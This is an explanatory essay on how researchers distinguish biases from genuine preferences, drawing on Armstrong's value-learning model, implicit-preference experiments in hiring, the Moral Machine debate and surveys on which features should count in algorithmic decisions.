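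To make the idea precise, Armstrong described a simplified person who has to price a bar of chocolate. This person has a modeller, which works out what matters in the situation, and an assessor, which produces a price. Both receive everything the person sees. The modeller then sends a question to the assessor and outputs whatever price comes back.

In one scenario, the person watches a film scene in which someone wonders what to pay for a bar and spins a wheel that lands on either £0.01 or £100. In another, the scene shows someone eating a bar that turns out to have nuts or no nuts. The person then says what they would pay for the same bar. They offer £1 after seeing £0.01 or a bar without nuts, and £3 after seeing £100 or a bar with nuts. To an outside observer, the wheel and the nuts have the same effect on the offer.

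The two cases differ internally. After the wheel, the modeller passes the assessor only a bar of chocolate to value. The number still affects the valuation because the assessor also receives the film as input. After the scene with the nuts, the modeller passes on a bar of chocolate with nuts. Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that important variables the modeller does not pass on are not part of the reward. Under this assumption, the effect of the wheel is a bias, and the taste for nuts is probably a preference.

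Because the result depends on an agent's inner workings and not on its prices, two agents can behave identically in every situation and want different things. Armstrong also describes an agent that offers the same prices, but whose modeller passes on the number from the wheel and leaves out the nuts. Under the same assumption, that agent has a preference about the number and a bias about the nuts. Armstrong accepts this conclusion but would not call the agent human.

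### Applying the assumption to race

The hiring manager reads a file with the applicant's name at the top, and the name reaches both the modeller and the assessor. The modeller passes the assessor only the applicant's six years of experience and test score of 80, and the assessor returns a rating of 6.9. Race affected that rating, although the modeller did not pass it on. On Armstrong's assumption, race is therefore not something the manager wants to count, which agrees with what the manager says. A deliberate racist's modeller does pass on the applicant's race, so the assumption gives no reason to treat the points he deducts as a mistake.

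The assumption covers only what the modeller leaves out, so the person may not value everything the modeller includes. A manager who suspects a bias might think about an applicant's race in order to add the half point back, and another might treat race as evidence about something else. Both managers pass race on without valuing it for its own sake.

Self-deception is harder to handle. Suppose a manager wants white colleagues but cannot admit it, and so asks whether each applicant will "fit in". The question doesn't mention race, so the half point counts as a bias, even though the manager wants its effect.

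An experiment on hiring suggests that people do rearrange their reasons in this way. In *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2024) asked employers how well each of two qualifications predicted performance in a job. Employers who had chosen a man seemed to justify the choice partly by giving more importance to whichever qualification he had. In Armstrong's terms, the modeller passes on the qualification and leaves out the candidate's sex. The assessor would get the same question whether the employer had an unwanted stereotype or wanted to hire men and needed an excuse.

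The assumption can also go wrong in the other direction. When Huckleberry Finn considers whether to betray Jim, he thinks about theft and sin. If his respect for Jim affects what he does without entering his deliberation, then on Armstrong's assumption it is a bias. Arpaly would say that it shows what Huck cares about. The assumption treats explicit reasoning as authoritative, which Arpaly denies, so it cannot settle her dispute with people who trust a person's stated principles.

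Identifying features in a real brain is also difficult in practice because its internal signals have no labels, whereas the variables in the chocolate model come with labels such as "nuts", which Armstrong stipulates are accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer would first have to find out what the brain's signals mean, and deciding that is itself part of interpreting the person.

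### Learning from a few labelled examples

One could instead give an AI system some examples of biases and preferences and let it generalise. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how this might go well or badly. In the optimistic scenario, people label a few cases, such as telling the system that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational, and the system forms categories close to the human ones. It can then learn from psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias, which contain far more information about people's minds than the labels do. Without the labels, the system could treat those texts only as more behaviour to predict, as one might treat a dishonest politician's speech, and not as true descriptions of people.

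In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases overlap too much for a few examples to separate them. Brains reuse the same mechanisms for different purposes. Moral preferences about purity, for example, seem to draw on disgust. The system's categories would match the human ones on the labelled cases but go wrong elsewhere, and each correction would extend the match only slightly. Greater intelligence would not solve this, because the system would still lack information about how people want the categories separated.

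Books might not help either, since a reader already needs some idea of what a preference is to learn about preferences from them. Armstrong's example is a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Before treating this as a ranking of three outcomes, a sensible reader asks whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how war has changed since. Answering these questions requires an understanding of people that the system is still trying to acquire.

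Racial bias is one of Armstrong's reasons for taking the pessimistic scenario seriously. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, as the chocolate model shows, but that racial bias seems to have a different "type signature", a programmer's term for the kinds of input a function takes and output it gives. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as having been predictable, seems to him to have yet another type signature. If some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble each other, examples of one bias may be little help in recognising another.

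Armstrong does not explain in that post how anchoring differs from racial bias, and elsewhere he says a prejudice has the same form as a preference. The experiments on discrimination give a better reason to distinguish the two. Anchoring shifts the number a person gives towards another number. Race can change how hostile a face looks, how important a credential seems, or how likely an employer thinks someone is to leave, and it can also lower a rating directly. A system that had learned from anchoring to disregard numbers people had just heard could not apply that lesson to these effects of race.

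In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested a way to need fewer labels. Biases such as racial bias often affect what people do more than what they approve of. A system could compare the manager's own ratings with the manager's verdicts on someone else's ratings, and treat a difference as a sign of bias. This would probably catch the half point if the manager disapproved on seeing it. But it relies on approval being the better guide to preferences, and it would miss any bias that affected both actions and approval.

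Language models have since learned from human writing to use words such as "bias" and "preference" much as people do, which fits the optimistic scenario. That is enough to classify anchoring as a bias, since almost everyone agrees that it is one, but it doesn't settle cases like the rude seller, where people disagree.

### Inconsistent choices and hidden preferences

Choices can show that a person is not following a single, consistent ranking of the options, although they cannot identify the reward. *Implicit Preferences* (Cunningham and de Quidt, 2022) presents a method for finding such inconsistencies. Its main example is another hiring manager, who chooses between a man and a woman, each with either an MBA or a PhD. The manager always picks the woman when the two have the same degree and always picks the man when their degrees differ.

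These choices form a cycle. The manager prefers a woman with an MBA to a man with an MBA, the man with the MBA to a woman with a PhD, the woman with the PhD to a man with a PhD, and the man with the PhD to the woman with the MBA. No ranking of the four candidates could produce these choices. Cunningham and de Quidt call the pattern a "figure 8", after its shape in a diagram, and conclude that the manager has an explicit preference for women and an implicit preference for men.

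By "implicit" they do not mean unconscious. They mean that a preference has more influence on a decision when the options also differ in other ways. They write the value of a candidate x, when the manager is comparing x with another candidate z, as:

u(x, z) = v(x) + Σ xᵢκᵢθᵢ(x, z)

Here v(x) is the explicit value of the candidate, which does not depend on who else is available. The sum runs over the candidate's features. For sex, xᵢ is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The term κᵢ gives the direction of the implicit preference, and is 1 if it favours men, −1 if it favours women and 0 if there is none. The term θᵢ is the influence of that preference in this comparison.

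Cunningham and de Quidt restrict θᵢ because the formula would fit almost anything if θᵢ could take any value in any comparison. They assume that influence depends only on which features the two candidates share. Under a second assumption, which they call dilution, an implicit preference about sex has more influence when the candidates differ in sex and degree than when they differ in sex alone.

Suppose that both degrees are worth 7, that the manager explicitly adds 0.3 for a woman, and that the implicit preference favours men. Let its influence be 0.1 when only sex differs and 0.4 when the degrees differ too.

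| Comparison | Value of the woman | Value of the man | Who is hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same degree | 7 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 7.2 | 7 + 0.1 = 7.1 | The woman |
| Different degrees | 7 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 6.9 | 7 + 0.4 = 7.4 | The man |

The method works only if the manager is nearly indifferent between the degrees. If a PhD were worth 0.6 more than an MBA, a woman with a PhD would score 7.5, a man with an MBA would score 7.4, and the woman would get the job. The circle would disappear, but the implicit preference would be just as strong. A manager with consistent choices may therefore still have an implicit preference.

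The main theorem states when a set of decisions is compatible with a proposed list of implicit preferences. Informally, one looks for circles like the manager's and checks where in each circle the supposedly favoured candidates win. If someone implicitly prefers men, men should do better where that preference has more influence. If men win only where its influence is weak and lose where it is strong, an implicit preference for men cannot explain the circle.

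Some patterns of choices would refute the theory altogether. Suppose a manager preferred women to men among candidates with MBAs but men to women among those with PhDs, and also preferred MBAs to PhDs among men but PhDs to MBAs among women. These four choices form a circle too, but the two candidates in each comparison differ in just one feature. The implicit preference about sex would have the same influence in both comparisons between a man and a woman, and the implicit preference about degrees would have the same influence in both comparisons between an MBA and a PhD, so no implicit preference could explain the circle.

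A simpler explanation of the figure 8 might be that people pay less attention to sex when they have more to compare. That would weaken the manager's preference for women when the degrees differ, but would not turn it into a preference for men. Alternatively, the manager might prefer women but infer that a degree is more valuable when a man holds it. Cunningham and de Quidt consider this far-fetched, since being male would have to count against a candidate while making his degree look better.

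### What the method has found

Cunningham and de Quidt tested their method on data that other researchers had collected for different purposes. One set came from an experiment by Exley (2016), in which people chose between sure payments and lotteries, with the money going either to themselves or to charity. Exley had found that people used risk as an excuse not to give, because they were more put off by risk when the lottery was for charity than when it was for themselves.

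The reanalysis covered 86 participants, who each made the relevant choices at seven different odds. It classified 44 of them, or 51 percent, as implicitly selfish because at least once they favoured charity when only the recipient differed but chose more selfishly when risk differed as well. A separate classification of the same 86 found that 26 were implicitly averse to risk and 13 were implicitly drawn to it. These attitudes to risk did not differ meaningfully between the implicitly selfish participants and the rest.

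One such pattern is weak evidence about an individual. Completely random choices would have produced one of the three patterns about a quarter of the time, and participants' actual choices did so 33 percent of the time. The evidence for selfishness is stronger than this suggests, since the selfish pattern was the most common of the three and 33 of the 44 people showed it at least twice. But the experiment could not have detected implicit generosity, so it cannot show that selfishness is the more common hidden preference. Cunningham and de Quidt also had to infer the choice between a sure payment to charity and a sure payment to oneself from participants' answers to an earlier question.

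The other data came from DeSante (2013), who asked a representative sample of Americans to recommend welfare payments. Each participant saw two applications side by side and could give the applicants up to $1,500 in total, with the rest going to reduce the government deficit. The names suggested that the applicants were black (Latoya and Keisha) or white (Laurie and Emily). Some participants also saw an assessment of each applicant's work ethic.

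Giving a white applicant more than a black applicant in the same pair looks like racial discrimination, but a participant could give two black applicants little for any number of reasons. Cunningham and de Quidt therefore assumed that an implicit racial preference would have more influence when both applicants were of the same race. This assumption goes beyond dilution. The gap in favour of white applicants was $71 wider in same-race pairs than in mixed pairs when the forms did not mention work ethic (p = .02), and $66 wider when they did (p = .08, not significant at the 5 percent level).

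These results, from 753 participants, fit an implicit preference for white applicants on average. They do not show that any one participant had conflicting attitudes, because each person judged only one pair.

Barron and colleagues looked for such conflicts in individuals by having 240 participants act as employers and make nine choices between candidates for a logic task. The candidates had already done the task, and some had certificates for scoring in the top 30 percent on a general knowledge quiz or a word puzzle. Employers earned €6 if they picked the better performer. The choice had no effect on the candidates, who never heard about it, so an employer who wanted to benefit men or work with them could not do so by choosing one.

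Employers chose the man 57 percent of the time when a man and a woman had the same certificate, and about 58 percent of the time when their certificates differed. These averages combine people with opposite tendencies, so their similarity doesn't show that hidden preferences made no difference. About 26 percent of employers openly favoured men when the certificates were the same, and 13 percent openly favoured women. When the certificates differed, the employers who had openly favoured women chose men about as often as those who had openly favoured men.

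Barron and colleagues estimate that 4 to 8 percent of all employers, or roughly 10 to 19 people, discriminated implicitly against women. Each employer made only one choice between a man and a woman with different certificates, so nobody could complete a figure 8. The estimate relies on comparing groups, although a separate test for circles of three choices also found implicit discrimination against women. The experiment shows that the method can detect implicit discrimination that does not show up in averages, but few people were involved.

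### Is the hidden preference the person's own?

Cunningham and de Quidt define implicit preferences by their effect on choices, and they describe three kinds of decision-maker who would all produce the figure 8. They do not claim that the pattern shows what the manager really wants.

| Decision-maker | Why the woman wins when only sex differs | Why the man wins when degrees differ too | What the hidden preference is |
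|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a rule | A rule requires hiring the woman if all else is equal | The rule no longer applies | A sincere preference for men |
| Manages an image | Choosing the man would reveal a preference for men | The choice reveals less, because the degree might explain it | A sincere preference for men |
| Has an unwanted association | The manager can tell that a good feeling about the man must be due to his sex, and disregards it | The feeling might be about his degree, so the manager disregards only part of it | An association that the manager does not think should count |

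The manager with the unwanted association works a little like Armstrong's modeller and assessor. The unconscious part of the mind passes an overall impression of each candidate to the conscious part, but not its source. Suppose the unconscious part adds half a point for being male. If two candidates have the same degree, the conscious part can attribute the whole half point to sex and remove it. If their degrees differ, some of the half point might reflect a real difference between the degrees, so removing all of it could be a mistake.

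In Armstrong's classification, this manager has a prejudice, whereas a manager who follows a rule or manages an image has a preference. The employers in Barron and colleagues' experiment are a third case. They were trying to pick the better performer, so what they hid was probably a belief that men are better at logic. The belief was mistaken, since the women had not done worse than the men. Armstrong would call that a bias in his narrow sense, because the employers had the right goal.

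These are different planners and rewards that produce the same policy, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. The figure 8 rules out a manager who ranks candidates consistently and always hires the higher one. It shows that sex affects the decision in two opposing ways, but not which of them the manager would endorse. The explicit preference is no better a guide to the manager's values than the implicit one, since it may be only a rule that the manager resents.

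The manager who marks black applicants down by half a point rates files one at a time. In all three of Cunningham and de Quidt's models, a hidden preference has the most influence in this setting because there is no matched file to make it obvious. The models therefore predict that the penalty would shrink if the manager rated two applicants with identical records, one black and one white, side by side. It would shrink whether the manager wants to be fair or only to look fair, so distinguishing these motives requires changing something other than the applicants. For example, one could let the manager rate in private, or show them the pattern and see whether they want to correct it.

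## What do people say when asked whether a feature should count?

Researchers could also ask the hiring manager whether race should count. Direct answers can differ from the weights that researchers infer from choices, and the largest dispute over such a difference is about self-driving cars. In an online experiment called the Moral Machine, people chose whom a car should save in an unavoidable accident, and on average they favoured women, the young and people of high status. When other researchers asked whether cars should take these features into account, most people said no.

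### How the Moral Machine inferred weights from choices

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Users saw drawings of a car whose brakes had failed. It would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and users clicked on the outcome they preferred. The characters could be human or animal, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status. The groups could also differ in size, whether they were in the car or on the road, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to save them.

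To find the weight of each of these nine features, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a method for working out how much each part of a complicated option contributes to people's choices. Suppose a user saves two children who are crossing legally and lets the car hit two elderly jaywalkers. The user might care about age, the law or both, and this one choice cannot show which. But the platform decided at random which pedestrians were breaking the law and which group would die if the car did nothing. Over millions of dilemmas, old characters were jaywalking about as often as young ones, so these other differences averaged out. Any remaining gap between how often users saved the young and how often they saved the old must come from age:

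weight of age = P(saved, if young) − P(saved, if old) = 0.49

One group survives in every dilemma, so users choosing between young and old saved the young about 74.5 percent of the time and the old about 25.5 percent.

The weight is an average over people as well as over dilemmas. The same weight could result if everyone favoured the young three times in four, or if half the users always saved the young and the other half ignored age. Economists would call these answers stated preferences, because the accidents were hypothetical. But in the dilemmas, users were never asked which features should count. Treating the weights as what people want therefore requires an assumption about how people choose, as it does with the manager's ratings.

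### Giving people the option of equal treatment

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray objected that the Moral Machine was bad at detecting when users wanted a feature ignored, because users always had to save one group and kill the other. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions about one feature at a time. About half had two options, such as programming cars to save women and kill men, or the reverse. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. When people had to pick a sex, 87.7 percent saved women, but 97.9 percent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

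These figures are compatible, because how much a feature seems to matter in a forced choice depends on what else the options differ in. Someone who thinks sex should not matter still has to pick one sex if the options differ in nothing else, and even a slight leaning then decides the answer. On the Moral Machine's scale, 87.7 percent against 12.3 percent would be a weight of about 0.75, well above the 0.49 for age. Yet sex had only a weak effect in the Moral Machine itself, where users could decide on other grounds, such as whether the car would have to swerve.

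Bigman and Gray suspected that the third option might have been popular because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, they changed it to say that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose this option when the feature was sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) or social status (84.7 percent). But 53.1 percent wanted cars to save people who were crossing legally over people who were not. One plausible reason is that jaywalking helps to cause the danger, while being old or male does not.

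In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One decided using only the number of people at risk and whether it would have to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, sex and status. Of the participants, 89.9 percent chose the first car. This is good evidence that people don't want all those personal features to count together, but weaker evidence about any one of them, because neither car matched the view of someone who wanted age to count but not the others.

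Bigman and Gray argue against basing policy on forced choices by imagining a Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Bigman and Gray think the same reasoning applies to sex, age and class. The thought experiment shows that a feature can affect people's choices even if they don't want it to count, but it doesn't show that this is true of age. Many people who would be appalled by a racist car might be comfortable with one that put children first.

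### How wording affects the answers

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, responded in the same journal with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They accept that how people are asked affects the result, but argue that this applies to Bigman and Gray's questions too. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds pleasant, but it would be equally accurate to say that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people, and fewer people would probably choose that. They point out that even the milder rewording in Bigman and Gray's second study reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

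With the new wording, support for ignoring age fell from 77.3 to 61.1 percent, while support for ignoring sex fell only from 97.9 to 92.6 percent. Differences between the participants may explain some of the drop, since the first study used samples chosen to resemble the two countries' populations and the second used whoever signed up on an online work platform. But the pattern is consistent with wording mattering most where people have not made up their minds. Awad and colleagues raise this possibility when they suggest that the two methods might be measuring different parts of preferences that are still fragmented and inconsistent.

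Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, is a serious problem for a question about race in hiring, since even a manager who secretly wants white colleagues knows what the acceptable answer is. When many features vary at once, forced choices make it harder, though not impossible, for people to manage their image, because no single choice reveals much about the person making it.

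One criticism of the Moral Machine is that it could not detect a preference for equality. The reply is that every dilemma involved at least two features, so users who thought age should not count could have decided on some other basis. If millions had done so, age would have had a weight near zero. This reply is only partly convincing, because it assumes that people who want to ignore a feature succeed in ignoring it. The hiring manager wants to ignore race but marks black applicants down anyway, and a Moral Machine user with the same problem would have added to the weight of a feature they rejected. Awad and colleagues concede that users could not explicitly say that a feature should be left out.

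### What Moral Machine users said about their own choices

The reply's best evidence comes from a previously unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, users could choose to help explain their decisions. Those who agreed saw a slider for each of the nine features. The one for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could put it in the middle if they wanted age to make no difference. No slider mentioned killing. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices they had just made. More than 99 percent of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, which left answers from 585,531 users.

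For eight of the nine features, users' slider answers largely matched their choices. Users had strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, the young over the old and legal pedestrians over jaywalkers, and they endorsed all four preferences on the sliders. Their choices had shown weak preferences for women, fit people, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course, and the most common slider answer for these was equal treatment.

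Social status was the only feature on which users' choices clearly differed from their slider answers. Their choices favoured people of high status, but their most common slider answer was that status should make no difference. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices "may well show an implicit bias against lower-status victims", and that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it. In Armstrong's terms this would be a prejudice. The sliders were a reasonable way to look for one, because users could see their own estimated preference and correct it.

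Some users may instead have wanted status to count and been embarrassed to say so. The published comparison is also between the crowd's average choices and the spread of its slider positions, so it does not show how many individuals contradicted themselves. In the original experiment, users in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Awad and colleagues thought that people might be absorbing the inequality around them, which fits an unintended bias. They also thought that weaker egalitarian norms might explain both the inequality and the choices, in which case some users might stand by their choices.

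People don't always favour equality when they can ask for it. Slider users could choose equal treatment of ages with one movement, but mostly didn't. An AI system that treated every group preference in people's choices as a bias to be removed would have been right about status but wrong about age, at least for these users. Whether cars should save the young first is a separate question, and a German ethics commission had ruled in 2017 that they must not distinguish between people by age or any other personal feature.

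The slider data have weaknesses too. Users had volunteered both for the game and for the extra page. More importantly, each slider started at an estimate from the user's choices, which could have anchored the answers close to those choices. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only sliders that users had moved, but those users may still not have moved them far enough. This makes the agreement on age less convincing than it looks, but the gap on status more convincing, because it appeared despite the starting position.

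### What "equal treatment" leaves open

Bigman later criticised both methods in a paper with a philosopher and a legal scholar, *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025). They agree that the Moral Machine should have offered a third option, but argue that "treat equally" is too vague. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. Treating them equally might mean giving each the same chance of survival, perhaps by tossing a coin. It might also mean ignoring their sex, which a car that never swerves does too, even though the woman then has no chance of survival.

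They propose calling the second idea impartiality, following the philosopher Bernard Gert, who considers a choice impartial if a certain kind of consideration doesn't influence it. This is close to Raz's idea of excluding a reason. Impartiality rules out some considerations but doesn't determine what the car should do, so the car needs a further rule, such as choosing at random, never swerving or saving the larger group. Similarly, leaving race out of the ratings doesn't settle how much weight the hiring manager should give experience relative to test scores.

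Some people use a looser notion of impartiality, which allows only morally relevant differences between people to count. Paulo and colleagues avoid it because it requires deciding which differences are relevant, which is what the surveys were meant to determine. A respondent who favours "equal treatment" in the looser sense might still think it fair to save a doctor before a criminal.

Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people about sex, status and age, replacing "treat equally" with one of three specific rules. Averaged over the three features, 76 percent chose the impartial option when it was not to swerve, 67 percent when it was to choose at random, and 61 percent when it was to alternate between the two kinds of victim. So some people who would like a feature ignored in principle apparently accept its use when they dislike the impartial rule on offer. Only 41 percent wanted age ignored, and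 the rest chose to save the young.

| Feature | Choices in the Moral Machine | Most common slider answer | Wanted it ignored (Bigman and Gray, second study) | Wanted it ignored (Paulo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Weakly favoured women | Equal treatment | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Social status | Favoured high status | Equal treatment | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | Strongly favoured the young | Save the young | 61.1% | 41.2% |

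The percentages change with the wording, and for age, so does the majority answer. But under each wording, people are most willing to ignore sex, then status, then age. Direct questions seem better at showing which features people object to most than exactly how many people object to each one.

### Which features people think are unfair to use

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Participants read that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide who could be released on bail. They then rated how far they agreed that it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information from the tool's questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 1 to 3 counts as unfair and 5 to 7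 as fair.

| Information about the defendant | Unfair to use | Fair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 3% | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 3% | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 24% | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | 29% | 62% |
| Personality | 44% | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 51% | 40% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 64% | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 67% | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 70% | 23% |
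| Education and behaviour at school | 71% | 21% |

These figures are for the 196 participants recruited through Amazon's online work platform, who were more educated and more liberal than Americans in general. The other 380 participants, who matched the census more closely, put the features in a similar order but agreed with each other less.

More than half of the first group rejected five of the ten features, and none of those five is a protected characteristic. A researcher who asked only about race and sex would have missed all these objections, which is one reason to ask people for a complete list of the factors that should count. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), a small study that let people write their own rules, found the same kind of objection. Nine participants wrote ten criteria that excluded particular features from a model's training.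 One of them ruled out gender, foreign-worker status and information about the applicant's telephone.

Agreement was high only for the two features that nearly everyone accepted. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0 (answers spread evenly over the options) to 1 (everyone gives the same answer). With ratings grouped into unfair, neutral and fair, current charges scored 0.78 and personality 0.14. The defendant's school record scored only 0.29, although 71 percent of people rejected it. About one person in five would disagree with an AI system that followed the majority on school records.

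### Why people reject a feature

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed eight properties of a feature that might explain these judgments, and had participants rate every feature on each. They then estimated how a one-point rise in each rating changed the odds that a person would call the feature fair, with the other ratings held fixed. An odds ratio above 1 means the property makes a feature seem fairer.

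| Property | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| It can cause the defendant to breach bail | 1.29 |
| One can assess it reliably | 1.27 |
| The defendant can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| It is private | 0.95 |
| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |
| Using it can harm legally protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Belonging to a protected group can cause it | 1.03 (not significant) |

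Relevance mattered by far the most to whether people called a feature fair. If someone were equally likely to call a feature fair or unfair, rating it one point more relevant would raise the probability of "fair" from 50 to about 71 percent. The two properties connected with discrimination made no detectable difference once the model included the other properties. But race and sex were not among the ten features, and including them might change this result, so it doesn't show that people are indifferent to discrimination.

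A single formula based on the eight ratings correctly predicted about 88 percent of the first group's judgments. Always guessing "fair", with neutral answers counted as fair, would have been right about 57 percent of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mainly about facts, especially causes. For example, two people may agree that it is wrong to punish defendants for things they cannot control, but disagree about whether defendants can control who their friends are. If they are right, better evidence could settle many disputes over which features should count.

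That conclusion is probably too hopeful. Participants rated whether information was "relevant for making this decision", and some may have taken this to mean that it should affect the decision. Relevance, the strongest predictor of the fairness judgment, would then be partly the same judgment. People may also first decide that a feature is unfair and then call it irrelevant, much as participants in the hiring experiments gave more importance to whichever qualification their favoured candidate had. A separate group who rated the properties without being asked about fairness gave similar ratings, so the fairness question did not distort them much. But people can already have an opinion about whether it is fair to use school records against defendants, and that opinion could affect their ratings even when they aren't asked about fairness.

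*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) asked 329 people the same kind of question about eight features and found that their political views also influenced their answers.

### Asking about race

More recent work has included protected characteristics. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 American graduates which information a tool for predicting reoffending should use. Criminal history was chosen by 91.5 percent, age by 35.5 percent, sex by 17.5 percent and race by 6.0 percent. Age was again the personal feature respondents were most willing to count.

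Before answering that question, the participants had judged 14 pairs of real defendants with very similar criminal records, one classed as high-risk and the other as low-risk. Some saw only the records, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. People who saw only the records called the difference in classification fair 54 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people who also saw race, a gap that chance could easily explain. Participants who mentioned race when explaining their answers usually said it should make no difference. In this case what people said about race matched how they judged, but the test would have missed some biases. Because Nguyen and colleagues pooled the answers for all the pairs, a tendency to excuse harsh predictions about black defendants could have cancelled out a tendency to object to harsh predictions about white ones.

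Because 94 percent of people leave race off the list, the hiring manager's statement that race should not count is weak evidence of this particular manager's values. Almost anyone would say the same, whether from conviction or because they know it is expected. An answer about school grades or neighbourhoods is more informative, because people disagree about those features and face less pressure to give one answer.

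Nearly everyone surveyed says race should not count, but people disagree about using it to help disadvantaged groups. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, described algorithms for hiring and bail to 1,193 people in two experiments. Participants of every political leaning liked an algorithm that treated all groups alike and condemned one that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about one that favoured groups that had historically suffered discrimination. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the neutral algorithm, while conservatives thought it as unfair as the one that favoured the privileged. In bail decisions, racial minorities and the majority disagreed about it. Some people who say in surveys that race should not count may therefore mean only that it should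 not count against minorities.

A direct question about a feature also leaves out the trade-offs of acting on the answer. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, had Americans choose between algorithms that leave out protected characteristics and less accurate ones that reduce the gaps between groups. Support for reducing the gaps fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew. A forced choice has an advantage here over a direct question, which lets people say they want both fairness and accuracy without having to give up some of one to get the other.

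## How does asking "should X matter" differ from asking which factors alone should matter?

Someone who wanted to know the hiring manager's values could ask "Should race matter?", but the answer would cover only that one feature. They could instead ask "Which factors alone should matter?" The answer to that is a complete list of the features that should count, so anything the manager leaves out should have no effect, including features that nobody has thought of.

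Asking which factors alone should matter gets much more information than asking whether one factor should. Suppose an application has ten features, each of which may or may not be relevant. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of relevant features. Answering "no" about race rules out the half that include it and leaves 512, while a complete list of relevant features leaves one. The list also answers every "should X matter" question. If only experience and test scores should count, then race, accent and hobbies should not.

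Unlike a perfectly consistent manager, real people sometimes contradict their own list of the only factors that should matter when asked about a single feature, partly because they forget things. For example, a manager who lists only experience and test scores would presumably still want to reject an applicant who had forged a degree certificate. Answering "no" when asked whether race should matter avoids this problem because it doesn't rule out any other feature.

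### Features that stand in for race

A proxy is a feature that carries information about another feature, as a person's postcode may carry information about their race. Suppose the manager now marks applicants out of 100 and deducts 4 points from those in a district where 70 percent of the black applicants and 20 percent of the white applicants live.

average deduction for black applicants = 0.7 × 4 = 2.8

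average deduction for white applicants = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8

Race has no weight in this rule. Black and white applicants from the district lose the same 4 points, and an experiment with matched résumés would find no effect of race if the addresses matched too. But black applicants lose 2 points more on average. A manager who had said only that race should not matter could keep the deduction, while one who had said that test scores and experience alone should matter would have to drop it, which would remove the 2-point gap. Any gap that came from differences in test scores or experience would remain.

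Asking "should the district matter?" would also expose the deduction, but only if the questioner already suspected it. Even then, the manager might start using the applicant's school or the length of the commute, whereas a list of the only factors that should matter rules out all of these at once.

The manager may still care about race even though the rule gives it no weight. If the manager adopted the deduction out of worry about long commutes, the district counts only as evidence that an applicant will be late. If the manager adopted it because black people live there, race is the whole reason for the rule, although it doesn't appear in the formula. The ratings would be the same in both cases. To tell which reason the manager had, one could ask whether the manager would keep the deduction if 70 percent of the white applicants lived in the district instead.

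### What happens when a question names race

The dispute over the Moral Machine showed that wording affects answers, and mentioning race has its own effect. Madva's *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias* discusses an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues (2000) in which participants read about an insurance executive choosing where to sell home insurance. Each year, fire or break-ins damaged 10 percent of houses in three towns and less than 1 percent in three others. Some participants also read that the high-risk towns were 85 percent black and the low-risk towns were 85 percent white.

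All participants read about the same risks. Those who read nothing about race tended to say the executive should charge more in the high-risk towns. Those who knew the towns' racial make-up insisted on the same premium everywhere, liberals most strongly.

Madva suggests that race changed the problem people thought they were solving. The experimenters had said only that they were studying how people make judgments. The task looks like a question about profit until race is mentioned, and then it looks like a question about how to avoid prejudice, or even how to make up for past injustice. The liberals who wanted equal premiums gave reasons that support this. They objected to harming people who were already disadvantaged, and did not dispute the statistics or claim that equal premiums would make more money. Madva argues that a better test would be to tell everyone to maximise profit and see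 whether race still changed their answers.

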